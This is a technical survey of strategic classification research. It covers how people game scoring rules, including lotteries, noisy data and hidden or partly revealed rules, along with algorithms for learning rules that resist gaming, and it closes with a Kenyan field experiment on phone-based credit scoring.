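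Geary and Gouk (2025), in *Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers*, argue that randomising between rules works better than any fixed rule if the best fixed rule makes some mistakes and there are two equally good rules that people would game in different ways. This could happen when two sets of features contain much the same information, because gaming both takes more of an agent's budget than gaming one.

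These conditions aren't quite sufficient. The proof assumes that the decision-maker makes fewer mistakes when people game the wrong rule, but a qualified person who games the wrong rule may be rejected. If both rules are already as accurate as the features allow, no lottery can improve on them. Geary and Gouk are right that the best lottery is never less accurate than the best single rule, since a lottery can give one rule a probability of 1.

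### Objections to lotteries

A lottery discourages gaming only if people have to act before the draw. The ramp is equivalent to a cut-off drawn uniformly between 0.4 and 0.6. If the decision-maker announced the drawn cut-off before people responded, people would game it like any other, and accuracy would average 70.7%. *On Randomized Algorithms in Online Strategic Classification* distinguishes the two cases and studies learning algorithms for the case where people see the draw before responding.

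As in Frankel and Kartik's model, the decision-maker will be tempted to break its commitment. Once people have left their scores unchanged, switching to a sharp cut-off of 0.5 would recover the lost third of a percentage point of accuracy. Braverman and Garg prove that this temptation arises whenever a randomised rule on a single feature is more accurate than every sharp one.

Applicants can also have more reason to game a randomised rule if they can try more than once. Suppose two lenders use the same ramp with separate draws, and each applicant needs only one loan. Someone who moves from 0.4 to 0.5 has an even chance with each lender, so a 75% chance of getting a loan. That chance is worth 0.15, and the move costs 0.1. Everyone from 0.35 up to 0.5 now moves to 0.5. A second application to the same lender would have the same effect if it came with a new draw. Braverman and Garg note that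 the right probabilities depend on the number of decision-makers, who would have to coordinate, and that each has little reason to hold back for the good of the whole market.

Many people would also object to treating similar cases differently. Braverman and Garg point out that the law may require identical outcomes for applicants with identical features. Geary and Gouk, whose work the banking group NatWest funded, accept that regulations may limit the use of lotteries but suggest that these rules may need rethinking.

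Zuo and Khalili (2026), in *Individual Fairness In Strategic Classification*, prove that sharp cut-offs violate individual fairness, the principle that similar people should be treated similarly. If the cut-off is 0.7 and each person's budget lets them raise their score by up to 0.2, a person who starts at 0.501 gets in and one who starts at 0.499 doesn't. Under the ramp, where the chance of acceptance rises gradually with the score, their chances are 50.5% and 49.5%. They give conditions under which a randomised rule is individually fair and find the best such rule by linear programming. In their experiments on real data, this rule reduced unfairness and improved the trade-off between fairness and accuracy.

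A decision-maker could also publish the range from 0.4 to 0.6, wait for the applications, and then draw a single cut-off for everybody. Each person would face the same odds as under the ramp, so nobody would move, but two applicants with the same score would get the same decision. Accuracy would be between 74% and 75%, depending on the draw, and applying twice in the same round wouldn't help.

### Noisy data instead of a lottery

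Braverman and Garg's solution is to use noisier data. A student can cram for an exam but can't fully control how well they sleep the night before, so even with a sharp cut-off on the exam score, their chance of passing rises gradually with how well prepared they are, as it would with a ramp. In the example with two feature values, suppose unqualified people show the higher value half the time by chance. Accepting only the higher value is then right 75% of the time, nobody games it, and the decision-maker has no reason to change the rule.

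Noise can also help when gaming costs differ between groups. Braverman and Garg consider two equally qualified groups with bell-shaped scores. With exact scores, the most accurate single cut-off again favours the larger group, as long as the difference in costs isn't extreme. With enough noise, nobody games and the decisions are equally accurate for both groups.

Adding noise to the score can also raise overall accuracy. In one of their cases, the two groups are the same size and gaming costs one group ten times as much as the other. By their formulas, gaming reduces an exact score's advantage over guessing to 88% of what it would be if nobody gamed, whereas a noisy score keeps 91%.

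A decision-maker can commit to using noisy data by limiting the information it receives, which is easier than promising to ignore information it already has. The scoring company in Ball's model helps lenders in a similar way. With noisy data, luck still affects who is accepted, but applicants with identical records get identical decisions.

### Hiding the rule

People know the odds in a lottery, but if a decision-maker hides a fixed rule, the result depends on people's beliefs about it, which may be wrong. The table shows accuracy in the one-score example when everyone has a budget of 0.2 and the same belief about the cut-off.

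| True cut-off | People think it is 0.1 lower | People know it | People think it is 0.1 higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 75% | 71% | 74% |
| 0.7 | 71% | 75% | 74% |

Secrecy helps a decision-maker who set the cut-off at 0.5 without allowing for gaming. It hurts one who raised the cut-off to 0.7, because qualified people who start between 0.5 and 0.7 need to know how far to move. Secrecy changes accuracy but doesn't save anyone money, since expenditure is 0.02 in every case. When people think the cut-off is lower than it is, everyone who pays to reach the supposed cut-off is rejected.

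In *Strategic Classification in the Dark*, Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021) define the price of opacity as the increase in error from hiding a rule. In their model, people estimate the hidden rule from past decisions. Suppose the published rule would be wrong about 5% of people, and hiding it changes the decision for 12%. At most 5% can go from a wrong decision to a right one, so at least 7% go from right to wrong, and the error rate rises by at least two percentage points. For one case with normally distributed scores, they prove that hiding the rule increases error exactly when it changes the decision for more than twice as many people as the published rule gets wrong.

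*Price of Transparency in Strategic Machine Learning* (Akyol, Langbort and Başar, 2016) divides the decision-maker's cost when the rule is public and people game it by the cost when the rule is hidden and they don't. This measure assumes that secrecy prevents all gaming, so it leaves out people who try to game a rule they can't see. Björkegren and colleagues later measured a cost of transparency in Kenya.

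### Revealing part of the rule

In *Bayesian Strategic Classification*, people hold the same beliefs about which rules are likely, and the decision-maker can truthfully tell them that some rules are not in use. For example, job seekers might form their beliefs from interview reports on Glassdoor, and an employer might then reveal which topics its interviews will cover.

In one of the paper's examples, scores are spread evenly from 0 to 2, and people who start at 1.9 or above are qualified. A person gains 1 from being accepted and loses an amount equal to the distance they move their score. If the rule is public, the best cut-off is 2, the top of the scale. Everyone who starts at 1 or above then games the rule by moving to 2, and accuracy is 55%.

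Now suppose the cut-off is 2, but people think there is a 90% chance that it is 1.8 and a 10% chance that it is 2. For someone already at 1.8 or above, moving to 2 raises their perceived chance of acceptance by ten percentage points, which is worth 0.1. Only people above 1.9 think the move worthwhile, so accuracy is 100%. Gaming expenditure also falls, from 0.25 to 0.205, so this dominates full disclosure on these two measures.

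However, 45% of the population, everyone from 0.9 to 1.8, uses budget to reach 1.8 and is then rejected. The result depends on people believing in a cut-off that isn't the real one, and they are unlikely to keep believing in it if they can see who gets in.

The decision-maker in this example does best by revealing nothing, since people are already considering only the two cut-offs it wants them to. Revealing part of the rule helps if they are considering other cut-offs too. Suppose they give a 50% chance to a cut-off of 1, and halve the other two probabilities. Moving to 2 now seems to raise their chance of acceptance by only five percentage points, so qualified people below 1.95 don't move, and accuracy is 97.5%. Ruling out the cut-off of 1 restores accuracy to 100%, while revealing the whole rule reduces it to 55%.

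The paper proves that working out what to reveal is NP-hard for arbitrary beliefs, even with a single score, though it gives efficient solutions for cases where people consider all the possible rules equally likely. People may also struggle to find their best response, because the work needed can grow exponentially with the number of possible rules.

Hikri and Rosenfeld let the decision-maker choose the rule together with the uncertainty around it. People know which rules are possible, but the model doesn't require them to assign probabilities to those rules. Ambiguity helped in the simulation described earlier, but Hikri and Rosenfeld accept that full disclosure can be better.

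Wang, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Algorithmic Transparency With Strategic Users*, compare a firm that makes its algorithm transparent with one that keeps it opaque. They find that the firm benefits from transparency under a broad set of conditions, and that in some cases its predictions become more accurate. They argue that this is because transparency can motivate people to invest in features the firm values, even when the opaque algorithm relied largely on features that correlate with the outcome but don't cause it and are very easy to improve. The firm may gain from transparency while the people it scores end up worse off.

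## Finding efficient rules from data

The examples so far came with formulas for who is qualified and what gaming costs, so we could find the best rule with calculus. A real decision-maker instead has records of past cases with known outcomes, and some idea of the costs. To find efficient rules, it has to simulate how the people in those records would respond to each candidate rule, then measure the resulting accuracy and gaming.

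### Two ways to trace a frontier

One method is to add a penalty for gaming. The decision-maker finds the rule that minimises

error + λ × gaming,

then repeats the search with other values of λ. A λ of zero gives the most accurate rule, and larger values give rules that provoke less gaming. The other method is to set a cap. The decision-maker finds the most accurate rule whose gaming is no higher than some limit, then varies the limit.

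Every rule that minimises the penalised total for a positive λ is efficient, since any rule that dominated it would have a lower total. But minimising this total can miss other efficient rules. Here are three invented rules, each with its accuracy minus λ times gaming expenditure.

| Rule | Accuracy after gaming | Gaming expenditure | λ = 1 | λ = 2 | λ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 78% | 0.05 | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.63 |
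| Q | 73% | 0.03 | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.64 |
| R | 70% | 0.01 | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.67 |

None of the three rules dominates another. With the penalty, P scores best for any λ below 2 and R scores best for any λ above 2. Q never scores best because, on a graph of accuracy against expenditure, it lies below the straight line from R to P, and the penalty never selects a rule below such a line. Capping expenditure at 0.03 does select Q, because the cap excludes P and Q is more accurate than R.

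The one-score example has a small dent of this kind when the measure is social burden. As λ rises, the penalised choice falls from a cut-off of 0.7 to about 0.286, then jumps to accepting everyone. This skips the efficient cut-offs between 0.2 and 0.286, but little is lost because all of them are less than 58% accurate.

Failing to find Q matters only if the decision-maker must commit to one fixed rule. If it can toss a coin to choose between P and R and publish the result before anyone responds, it averages 74% accuracy and expenditure of 0.03, which dominates Q.

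A cap is also easier to explain to a regulator than a value of λ. But it is harder to use in training, because any adjustment to the rule may breach the cap, and a rule that stays within the cap on the old records may exceed it on new people.

The decision-maker should measure the whole frontier on held-out data, meaning records that weren't used to choose the rules. Suppose 20 rules are all 70% accurate, and the decision-maker tests them on the same 200 records. Chance moves each result by about three percentage points, so if the rules' errors are unrelated, the best of the 20 will appear to be about 76% accurate. Every rule on a frontier was selected for its good results, so the frontier is especially likely to look better than it is. Testing on held-out records can't reveal a mistake about costs, however, because the simulated responses rely on the same assumptions.

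### An algorithm for separable costs

For separable costs, Hardt and colleagues reduce the search to a single number. In the simplest case, as with buying books, a set of features x has a price g(x), and a move costs

c(x, x′) = max{0, g(x′) − g(x)}.

People will change their features to be accepted if the change costs less than 2. If s is the lowest value of g among the features a rule accepts, then anyone whose own g is above s − 2 can present accepted features at a cost below 2, and nobody else can. So however complicated the rule is, a threshold that accepts any features with g of at least s would let in exactly the same people. Milli and colleagues later used similar reasoning to reduce rules to cut-offs on the outcome likelihood.

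The algorithm then chooses the threshold from m labelled records:

1. Work out g for each person in the records.
2. Add the budget of 2 to each of these values. This gives m candidate thresholds, each the highest that one of these people could reach. (If no possible features have exactly that value, use the highest value within reach.) Add one more candidate that rejects everyone.
3. For each candidate, assume that everyone who can afford to reach it does so, and count the wrong decisions.
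4. Publish the candidate with the fewest.

No other threshold needs checking, because the number of errors changes only when a threshold passes out of some person's reach.

Suppose there are six applicants in the one-score example, where the budget is 0.2. Those with scores of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.8 are qualified, and those with 0.3, 0.4 and 0.7 are not.

| Candidate cut-off | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1.0 | Reject everyone |
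|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest original score that gets in | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 | – |
| Errors | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 3 |

The algorithm chooses 0.7. A method that ignored gaming would choose 0.5, expecting one error, and make three.

Hardt and colleagues prove that with enough records, the chosen rule is very likely to be almost as accurate after gaming as the best rule of any kind. To be 95% sure of coming within ten percentage points of that rule's accuracy, their formula requires about 400,000 records. This figure is cautious, and sharper bounds for choosing a single threshold would require only a few thousand.

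The guarantee holds even when the true pattern of who is qualified is too complicated for any efficient algorithm to learn. Under gaming, every rule acts as a threshold, so a complicated rule has no advantage. But the guarantee is only relative to the best rule possible under gaming. If everyone has the budget to reach every threshold, even that rule is poor, and the algorithm's rule will be poor too.

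A stronger version of the theorem allows reusing the same records for different targets. For example, a school might first predict who will do well academically, and later use the same data to look for good student athletes. The guarantee covers all the targets in a given class at once, as long as the class isn't too complex for the amount of data.

### What separable costs assume

If g is a weighted sum of features, the algorithm weights each feature by the cost of changing it and uses the data only to choose the cut-off. A feature that doesn't help predict the outcome can therefore get more weight than one that predicts it well, if it is harder to change.

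This happens because separable costs let people offset the cost of one change with another. Suppose two features cost 2 and 1 per unit. A person can lower the first by one unit and raise the second by two at no cost, because g stays the same. A rule that weighted the features equally would give them an extra point for each swap, and they could repeat it as often as they liked. Only weights proportional to the costs prevent this. Under the per-unit costs described earlier, lowering one feature doesn't offset the cost of raising another, so the problem doesn't arise.

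Sundaram and colleagues object that the assumption is unrealistic because it implies that, for any two sets of features, an agent can change at least one into the other without effort. A student with an average grade of 85 and an SAT score of 1500 and a student with 95 and 1300 would each have to work to match the other's record, because they are good at different things.

Hardt and colleagues partly relax the assumption by allowing several separable costs. People can then game in k different ways and choose whichever has the lowest cost. The best rule sets a threshold on each of the k cost functions and requires applicants to meet them all. The data required grows roughly in proportion to k, but the algorithm has to try every combination of thresholds. With 1,000 records, there are about a thousand combinations for one cost function, a million for two and a billion for three.

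Any cost function on a finite set of possible features can be written as the minimum of separable cost functions. In the worst case, though, the number required is the square of the number of possible features, which makes the algorithm useless.

Finding the best rule is NP-hard when costs are metrics, meaning they behave like distances, so no efficient algorithm can solve every case unless P = NP. This holds even if the decision-maker knows who is qualified. In the proof, acceptance is worth 2 and every move costs either 1.5, which people will accept, or 2.5, which they won't. The proof encodes a logical formula in the population so that a rule can do substantially better than rejecting everyone only if some assignment of true and false satisfies the formula. An efficient algorithm for finding the best rule could therefore be used to decide whether such formulas can be satisfied, which is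 already known to be NP-hard.

The theorem concerns getting very close to the best accuracy, within a margin that shrinks as the population grows. It doesn't rule out a fast method that always comes within, say, one percentage point, or one that works well on ordinary data.

### Testing the algorithm on spam

Hardt and colleagues tested their algorithm on 7,076 short reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network for recommending places. Half of the reviews were spam. Of the 60 available features, they used the 15 that earlier work had found best at telling spam from honest reviews.

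They assigned the costs by hand, based on the revenue a spammer would lose. Removing a web address or phone number got a high cost because it would defeat the purpose of the message. Gaining followers also got a high cost, while adding words or capital letters got one a tenth as large. They call the exact numbers rather arbitrary.

The tests compared the algorithm with a linear support vector machine, a standard classifier that separates two groups with as wide a margin as it can. If the assumed costs had been exactly right, this classifier would have done very badly, since spammers could have raised their scores through free swaps. To make the test fairer, the simulated spammers' costs included a share of squared distance that the algorithm's assumed costs left out, which makes free swaps impossible. The algorithm's cost weights also contained random errors. In one set of tests, these weights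 pointed about 23 degrees away from the true ones. The algorithm still did better than the support vector machine once there was even a small amount of gaming.

Levanon and Rosenfeld (2021) reran the experiment in *Strategic Classification Made Practical* and got less favourable results. On data where guessing would be right half the time, a classifier that ignored gaming was right 81% of the time when nobody gamed and about 54% when people did. The algorithm for separable costs was right about 69% of the time when the true costs were almost purely linear, but its accuracy quickly fell to 50% as the share of squared distance in the costs grew. Hardt and colleagues had used shares of 10% and 30%, so the algorithm's robustness seems to depend on other details of the set-up, perhaps including how far people can move.

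Levanon and Rosenfeld's own method reached about 80% when the share of squared distance was at least a fifth. It had the advantage of being given the true costs. Both experiments simulated the gaming, so neither shows how real spammers would respond.

### Mixing two sets of weights

The support vector machine's weights reflect what predicts spam, and the algorithm's weights reflect what is expensive to fake. Hardt and colleagues also tried a hybrid that combines them:

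(1 − γ) × cost weights + γ × support vector machine weights.

The algorithm then chooses the cut-off as before. With γ = 0, this is the original algorithm. With γ = 1, it keeps the support vector machine's weights but raises the standard for acceptance to allow for gaming. They tried these two values and three in between, and plotted the accuracy of each against the amount of gaming. Hybrids were often more accurate than either of the methods they combine over a wide range of gaming.

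This is an early empirical trade-off curve, but it differs from the frontiers described earlier because its horizontal axis shows how far the simulated spammers could move, which the experimenters set, and not how much gaming each rule provoked. Readers therefore can't tell from the graph whether a hybrid reduced spending or social burden, but it can show whether a rule that resists gaming is less accurate when nobody games. The curve covers only mixtures of two particular sets of weights, and some other set might dominate them all.

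### Training through people's responses

Most modern classifiers learn by gradient descent, which repeatedly calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the error and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it. Gaming interferes with this because people's responses change abruptly. A small change in the weights usually changes nobody's decision to game, but occasionally one makes someone move all the way to the cut-off. The gradient is therefore zero in most places and undefined at these jumps.

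Levanon and Rosenfeld replace the sharp step from rejection to acceptance with a smooth S-shaped curve when they simulate people's responses. People then respond gradually as the rule changes, and training can proceed in four steps:

1. Simulate each person's response to the current rule.
2. Measure the error on the changed features.
3. Work out how a small change in the weights would affect this error, both directly and by changing how people respond.
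4. Adjust the weights and start again.

The first step is an optimisation problem, which the method solves through a series of simpler approximations, usually no more than five. A setting called the temperature controls how gradual the curve is. Training used a temperature of 1 and testing used 0.2, which brings the curve closer to a sharp step but still does not match it exactly.

The method works with a wider range of costs than Hardt and colleagues' algorithm and makes penalties easy to add. To penalise social burden, the program calculates it for the qualified people in the records and adds λ times the total to the quantity it minimises. Levanon and Rosenfeld also tried favouring rules that give people a higher average net benefit, and rules that offer recourse, meaning that people who would be rejected can change the decision within their budgets.

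They tested these penalties on 3,000 records of credit card customers, half of whom had defaulted. They used 60% for training, 20% for tuning and 20% for testing, and averaged the results over several random splits. For all three measures, a mild penalty brought a large improvement with little or no loss of accuracy.

This fits the one-score example, where a cut-off slightly below 0.7 reduces social burden while barely lowering accuracy. Small penalties should reduce accuracy very little wherever accuracy has a smooth peak, and the result is weaker evidence of how far accuracy would fall with larger reductions in social burden.

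Levanon and Rosenfeld describe the rules they get by varying λ as lying along the Pareto front, but strictly, these are the best rules that training found. Because the method uses penalties, it can miss rules on parts of the front that curve inward. Gradient descent can also settle on a rule that no small change improves, even though a very different rule would be better.

### Rules with curved boundaries

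Levanon and Rosenfeld's method requires the score to be linear in whatever people can change, but it can still handle some neural networks. In one test, a network used up to 14 periods of financial data to predict which firms would go bankrupt, and firms could alter only the latest period. The score was linear in the latest figures, so the method could be used, and the resulting network was about 15 percentage points more accurate than one that ignored gaming.

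*Non-Linear Strategic Classification Made Practical* (Geary, Gao and Gouk, 2026) removes this restriction. It models each person's response as a search for the lowest-cost features that meet two conditions: the rule must accept them, and they must cost less than acceptance is worth. The method adds a penalty for breaking each condition, then alternates between adjusting the features to reduce the total of cost and penalties, and raising the penalty for any condition that is still broken. If the final features fail either condition, the method models the person as keeping their original features.

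Because of this last check, everyone the program identifies as able to game the rule can do so. It may miss some people, so of two methods that use the check, the one that finds more gamers is closer to the true number. Geary and colleagues compared their method with an older one that treats a higher score as a reward in itself. On neural networks trained without regard to gaming, theirs found more gamers in eight of nine datasets. In one set of credit records, it found that 21% of people could game the network, compared with 5% for the older method. A rule can therefore look resistant to gaming just because the simulated agents are bad at gaming it.

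They then used these responses to train the network in two ways. One approach, adapted from *Performative Prediction*, repeatedly adjusts the network to fit people's current responses. The other, which they call the total gradient, also accounts for how those responses will change as the network changes. The table gives accuracy after simulated gaming for five of the nine datasets.

| Dataset | Training that ignores gaming | Repeated adjustment | Total gradient |
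|---|---|---|---|
| Bank customer churn | 80.8% | 81.3% | 85.5% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 61.2% | 60.8% | 64.2% |
| Houses | 93.3% | 95.1% | 96.0% |
| HR Analytics | 78.8% | 78.7% | 78.2% |
| Mobile c36 | 62.2% | 86.0% | 64.5% |

Geary and colleagues conclude that the total gradient consistently does better. It was the most accurate method in six datasets and tied for first in a seventh, though some of its leads were smaller than the margin of error. In the mobile data, however, it was more than 20 points behind repeated adjustment, so training can miss a much better rule. The experiments covered only one kind of neural network and didn't penalise social burden, although Geary and colleagues warn that networks trained to resist gaming can force qualified people to change their features or be rejected.

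### What gaming makes impossible

Without gaming, a large enough neural network can approximate almost any rule. *Strategic Classification with Non-Linear Classifiers* (Trachtenberg and Rosenfeld, 2025) proves that this is no longer true when people game the rule. If a rule accepts any point, everyone whose budget lets them reach that point gets in, so the accepted group can't be too small or have sharp outward corners.

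For example, an employer in the one-score case might want to hire only people who score between 0.45 and 0.55, because others would be underqualified or overqualified. No published rule can do this when the budget is 0.2, because accepting even a single score of 0.5 lets in everyone from 0.3 to 0.7.

This can limit accuracy. Suppose that people who score 0.5 are qualified, people who score 0.45 or 0.55 are not, and the three groups are the same size. The scores separate the groups perfectly, but any point that someone at 0.5 can reach can also be reached by at least one of the other groups. The decision-maker can therefore classify at most two of the three groups correctly, which it could achieve by rejecting everyone. Raising the standard for acceptance doesn't help here, although it fully restores accuracy for linear rules with a shared budget.

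In simulations with two overlapping groups, Trachtenberg and Rosenfeld calculated the highest accuracy that any rule could reach after gaming. This maximum fell as the groups became more mixed and as people could move further. When the groups were heavily mixed, it was still well above the accuracy of the best linear rule, so curved boundaries can be worth using despite the limits gaming imposes.

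### How much data a learner needs

The amount of data needed to choose a rule depends on how flexible the available rules are. The standard measure of flexibility is the VC dimension, the largest number of cases that the rules can sort in every possible way. Cut-offs on a single score have a VC dimension of 1, because they can accept or reject any one person but can't accept the lower of two scores while rejecting the higher.

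Sundaram and colleagues define a strategic version, which counts the ways that rules can sort people after they respond. If this dimension is D, the number of records needed to come within ε of the best available rule is at most proportional to

(D log(D/ε) + log(1/δ))/ε²,

where δ is the accepted chance of failure. Halving ε therefore requires a little over four times as much data.

For linear rules with n features, the ordinary VC dimension is n + 1. Sundaram and colleagues prove that the strategic dimension is also n + 1 if a given change costs everyone the same amount and the cost behaves like a distance, even when some people value acceptance more than others. Unequal budgets can reduce the best attainable accuracy, as in the one-score example, but finding the best linear rule doesn't take more data.

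But if different people find different kinds of change easy, the strategic dimension can be infinite even with just two features, so no amount of data guarantees a good choice. In the proof, everyone starts with identical features. For every possible group of people, there is a direction in which only the members of that group can all move easily. A straight boundary placed in that direction accepts them and nobody else, so linear rules can sort any number of people in every possible way. In practice, how hard each change is probably doesn't vary so freely from person to person, but the proof shows that any guarantee requires some assumption about how it varies.

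Cohen and colleagues get a more general guarantee by limiting each person to at most k possible moves. Any class of rules that is learnable without gaming then stays learnable with it, but requires roughly log k times as much data. Going from 10 possible moves to 1,000 about triples the data required.

They also show that some classes really do become this much harder to learn. A small version of their construction has two applicants, each of whom can submit one of four documents, and four possible rules:

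- The first rule accepts no documents.
- The second accepts only the first applicant's document 2.
- The third accepts only the second applicant's document 3.
- The fourth accepts document 4 from either applicant.

These rules cannot sort any two documents in all four ways, so the VC dimension is 1. But once the two applicants choose what to submit, different rules accept neither applicant, only the first, only the second, or both, so the strategic dimension is at least 2.

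Gaming can also make a class easier to learn, though not necessarily in a useful way. In the one-score example, suppose every rule in a class accepts scores of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, and may accept or reject any other score. The class has infinite VC dimension. With a budget of 0.2, everyone can reach an accepted score, so every rule accepts everyone and there is nothing left to learn. Trachtenberg and Rosenfeld prove that gaming reduces the dimension of several classes from infinite to zero. For many common classes, including most neural networks, they prove that gaming never reduces a finite dimension. They conjecture that gaming never makes a learnable class unlearnable when the budget limits how far agents can move, measured by an ordinary distance.

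### Learning one case at a time

A learner may instead classify people one by one and change its rule as it goes. The usual measure of success is the number of mistakes it makes, even if an adversary chooses who comes next. Let L be the worst-case number of mistakes that the best learner would make without gaming, when some available rule is always right.

Cohen and colleagues prove that, when the learner sees each person's original features before setting the rule, it can keep its mistakes to the order of L log k. A deterministic learner that sees features only after people have responded makes on the order of L × k mistakes in the worst case. With L = 5 and k = 100, these bounds are about 33 and 500 mistakes, ignoring constant factors. The second is larger because, after wrongly rejecting a qualified person, the learner can't tell which of that person's possible moves it should have accepted,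 so it has to consider them all.

Choosing rules at random helps for a while. *On Randomized Algorithms in Online Strategic Classification* gives a method whose expected number of mistakes over T rounds is on the order of √(T × L × log k). In the same example, this is about 180 after 1,000 rounds. The method occasionally publishes a rule that accepts everyone. Nobody then has reason to game, so the learner sees people's true features, but it also accepts some unqualified people. Over a long enough run, however, any learner, randomised or not, must make on the order of L × k mistakes.

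When no available rule is always right, regret measures how many more mistakes the learner makes than the best single rule in hindsight. The same paper reduces regret over T rounds from roughly T^(3/4) to √T, which is the best possible rate even without gaming. Over 10,000 rounds, ignoring other factors, this cuts the extra mistakes from 1,000 to 100. The learner must sometimes use rules from outside the class it is compared with to achieve this rate.

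All these bounds assume that the learner finds out whether each person was qualified, which may be expensive when it requires an expert's review. *The Active and Noise-Tolerant Strategic Perceptron* (Balcan and Beyhaghi, 2025) gives an algorithm for linear rules that needs only some of these labels. It requests labels only for people it has rejected, because they had no reason to change their features, and only when they are in a region where a label would be informative. To come within ε of the best rule, the numbers of labels and extra mistakes both grow roughly in proportion to n × ln(1/ε), where n is the number of features. Reducing ε from 10% to 1% therefore about doubles both.

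The proof assumes that people's original features are spread evenly through a ball, and that only a small share of labels, on the order of ε, disagree with the best linear rule. The algorithm would suit an employer who can have experts review rejected applications. It would be harder for a lender to use, because lenders normally learn whether people repay only if they lend to them.

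## What happened when people could game a real scoring rule

Most of the experiments described so far simulated gaming, so their agents did whatever the assumed costs implied. For *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (2025), Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight paid 1,557 people in Kenya according to real scoring rules and recorded how they responded. The three researchers know of no earlier work that estimated such rules and tested them under real manipulation.

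The experiment imitated digital credit, in which lenders score people by how they use their phones. At the time, 27% of Kenyan adults had such a loan outstanding. Gaming was already a problem. One fraudster spent months using 30 SIM cards to study a lender's approvals, then took $30,000 in a day. Financial regulations prevented the researchers from making loans, so they paid people based on predictions of characteristics such as their income.

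### Paying people for how they used their phones

Participants were adults in Nairobi who owned a smartphone and agreed to install an app. It recorded more than 1,000 measures of phone use, including calls, texts and battery level. Each week it offered a "challenge", and participants received their earnings by mobile money. There were three kinds of challenge:

- In control weeks, people earned the same however they used their phones. This showed their natural behaviour.
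- Under a simple rule, pay depended on one behaviour, at a randomly chosen rate. For example, someone might earn 12 shillings, about 12 US cents, for each call they received. Some rates were negative, so people lost money by doing more.
- Under a full rule, people could earn up to 1,000 shillings if the app guessed that they had some characteristic, such as a high income.

The full rules ran for the last eight weeks, ending in January 2020. The researchers randomly chose which characteristic each person's rule would predict, whether the rule accounted for gaming, and whether the person could see it. People who could see the rule got its formula and a calculator for trying out different behaviour. The online appendix to *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2026) gives one formula, which paid 200 shillings plus 5 for every 10 calls made, minus 1 for every 10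 texts sent and another 1 for every 10 texts sent or received in the evening.

### What each behaviour cost to change

The model of behaviour is Frankel and Kartik's, except that each behaviour has its own cost parameter c. Changing it by d costs a person with gaming ability γ an amount cd²/(2γ), so if the rule pays w for each unit, the best change is

d = wγ/c.

The random rates in the simple rules therefore make it possible to estimate c. If a small payment produces a large change, c must be small. The table gives these estimates as the change expected from someone with a gaming ability of 1.

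| Behaviour | Estimated change for each cent paid per unit |
|---|---|
| Texts sent | 29 |
| Texts received | 27 |
| Calls made | 2.1 |
| Calls received | 0.9 |
| Number of people who text the participant | 0.17 |

Texts were much easier to change than calls, and outgoing messages and calls were easier to change than incoming ones. Complicated measures, such as how much a person's texting varied from day to day, were harder to change than simple counts.

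The individual estimates are imprecise. In a simpler analysis, an extra cent per text led people to send 24.5 more texts a week, with a standard error of 16. But taken together, the results are strong evidence that people changed the behaviours they were paid to change (p < 0.001). Paying for one behaviour sometimes changed another. For example, people paid for missed incoming calls also sent more texts, perhaps to ask their contacts to ring them. Most of these side effects were estimated too imprecisely to use, so the researchers set all of them to zero.

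People who said they had advanced technical skills found gaming 9% easier on average, but observable traits like this did not explain most of the variation. Someone at the 90th percentile of gaming ability found it twice as easy to change their behaviour as someone at the 10th. People also differed most on the behaviours that were easiest to change, so those behaviours are unreliable for two reasons once a rule rewards them.

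### Putting the response inside the loss function

Both kinds of rule are linear, with a constant α and a weight w on each feature. Let n be a person's natural behaviour and y the payment that would be right for them. The standard rule minimises the average of

(y − α − wn)²,

which assumes that people will go on behaving naturally. The robust rule replaces natural behaviour with the predicted response:

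(y − α − w(n + wγ/c))².

The weight now appears twice, because it affects both what the rule pays for a behaviour and how much of that behaviour people produce. With several features, each one shifts according to its own weight and cost. The researchers fitted the robust rules in four steps:

1. Estimate each person's natural behaviour from the control weeks.
2. Estimate the cost of each behaviour, and how much gaming ability varies, from the simple rules.
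3. For each candidate rule, predict how everyone would respond and calculate the average squared error. Nobody's exact gaming ability is known, so average over random draws from its estimated distribution.
4. Choose the rule with the lowest error, after adding a penalty on large weights.

The standard rules used the same penalty, in a common method called LASSO that drops weak features altogether. Every rule had at most three features, so that participants could read it on a small screen. These were the two rules for predicting income, with weights in cents per action:

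| Feature | Standard rule | Robust rule |
|---|---|---|
| Texts sent | −0.395 | −0.107 |
| Texts received | 0.065 | 0 |
| Texts sent or received in the evening | 0 | −0.121 |
| Calls made | 0.625 | 0.542 |

Under the standard weight on texts sent, a person with a gaming ability of 1 has an incentive to send 0.395/0.035 ≈ 11 fewer texts a week. The robust weight reduces this to 3, though the penalty on evening texts adds a further incentive to text less. Calls are about 14 times as hard to change as texts, so the robust rule hardly lowers the weight on calls.

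By the same formula, most participants could gain little. Under the standard income rule, the best response would raise this person's payment by about 5 cents, and the effort of changing their behaviour would offset half of that gain. The average payment was $3.34, not far below the $4.80 of a typical digital loan, but most of it did not depend on gaming. The fraudster with 30 SIM cards had far more to gain, and used methods that a model of small changes in texting would not predict.

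Björkegren and colleagues also ran a simulation in which gaming did much more damage. An ordinary regression's squared error rose from 0.25 on ungamed data to about 4,200 once people responded. The robust rule's error was only 6.9 after gaming, but this robustness required a worse fit to the ungamed data, where its error was 7.3, almost 30 times the ordinary regression's.

### How the two rules compared

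The loss of accuracy was much smaller in the field. The table combines the results for all eight characteristics, including income, intelligence, marital status and technical skills. The error is the root-mean-square difference, in dollars, between what people received and what they should have received.

| | Standard rule | Robust rule |
|---|---|---|
| Ungamed data | $3.66 | $3.74 |
| Forecast if people can see the rule | $7.78 | $4.02 |
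| Actual, rule secret | $3.78 | $3.71 |
| Actual, rule disclosed | $4.64 | $4.13 |

The robust rule was 2% worse on ungamed data and 11% better when people could see it (p = 0.021). The results for secret rules cover 1,344 person-weeks and those for disclosed rules cover 2,544. For income alone, the disclosed robust rule was 5% better, but this result covers only 164 person-weeks and could easily be due to chance (p = 0.495).

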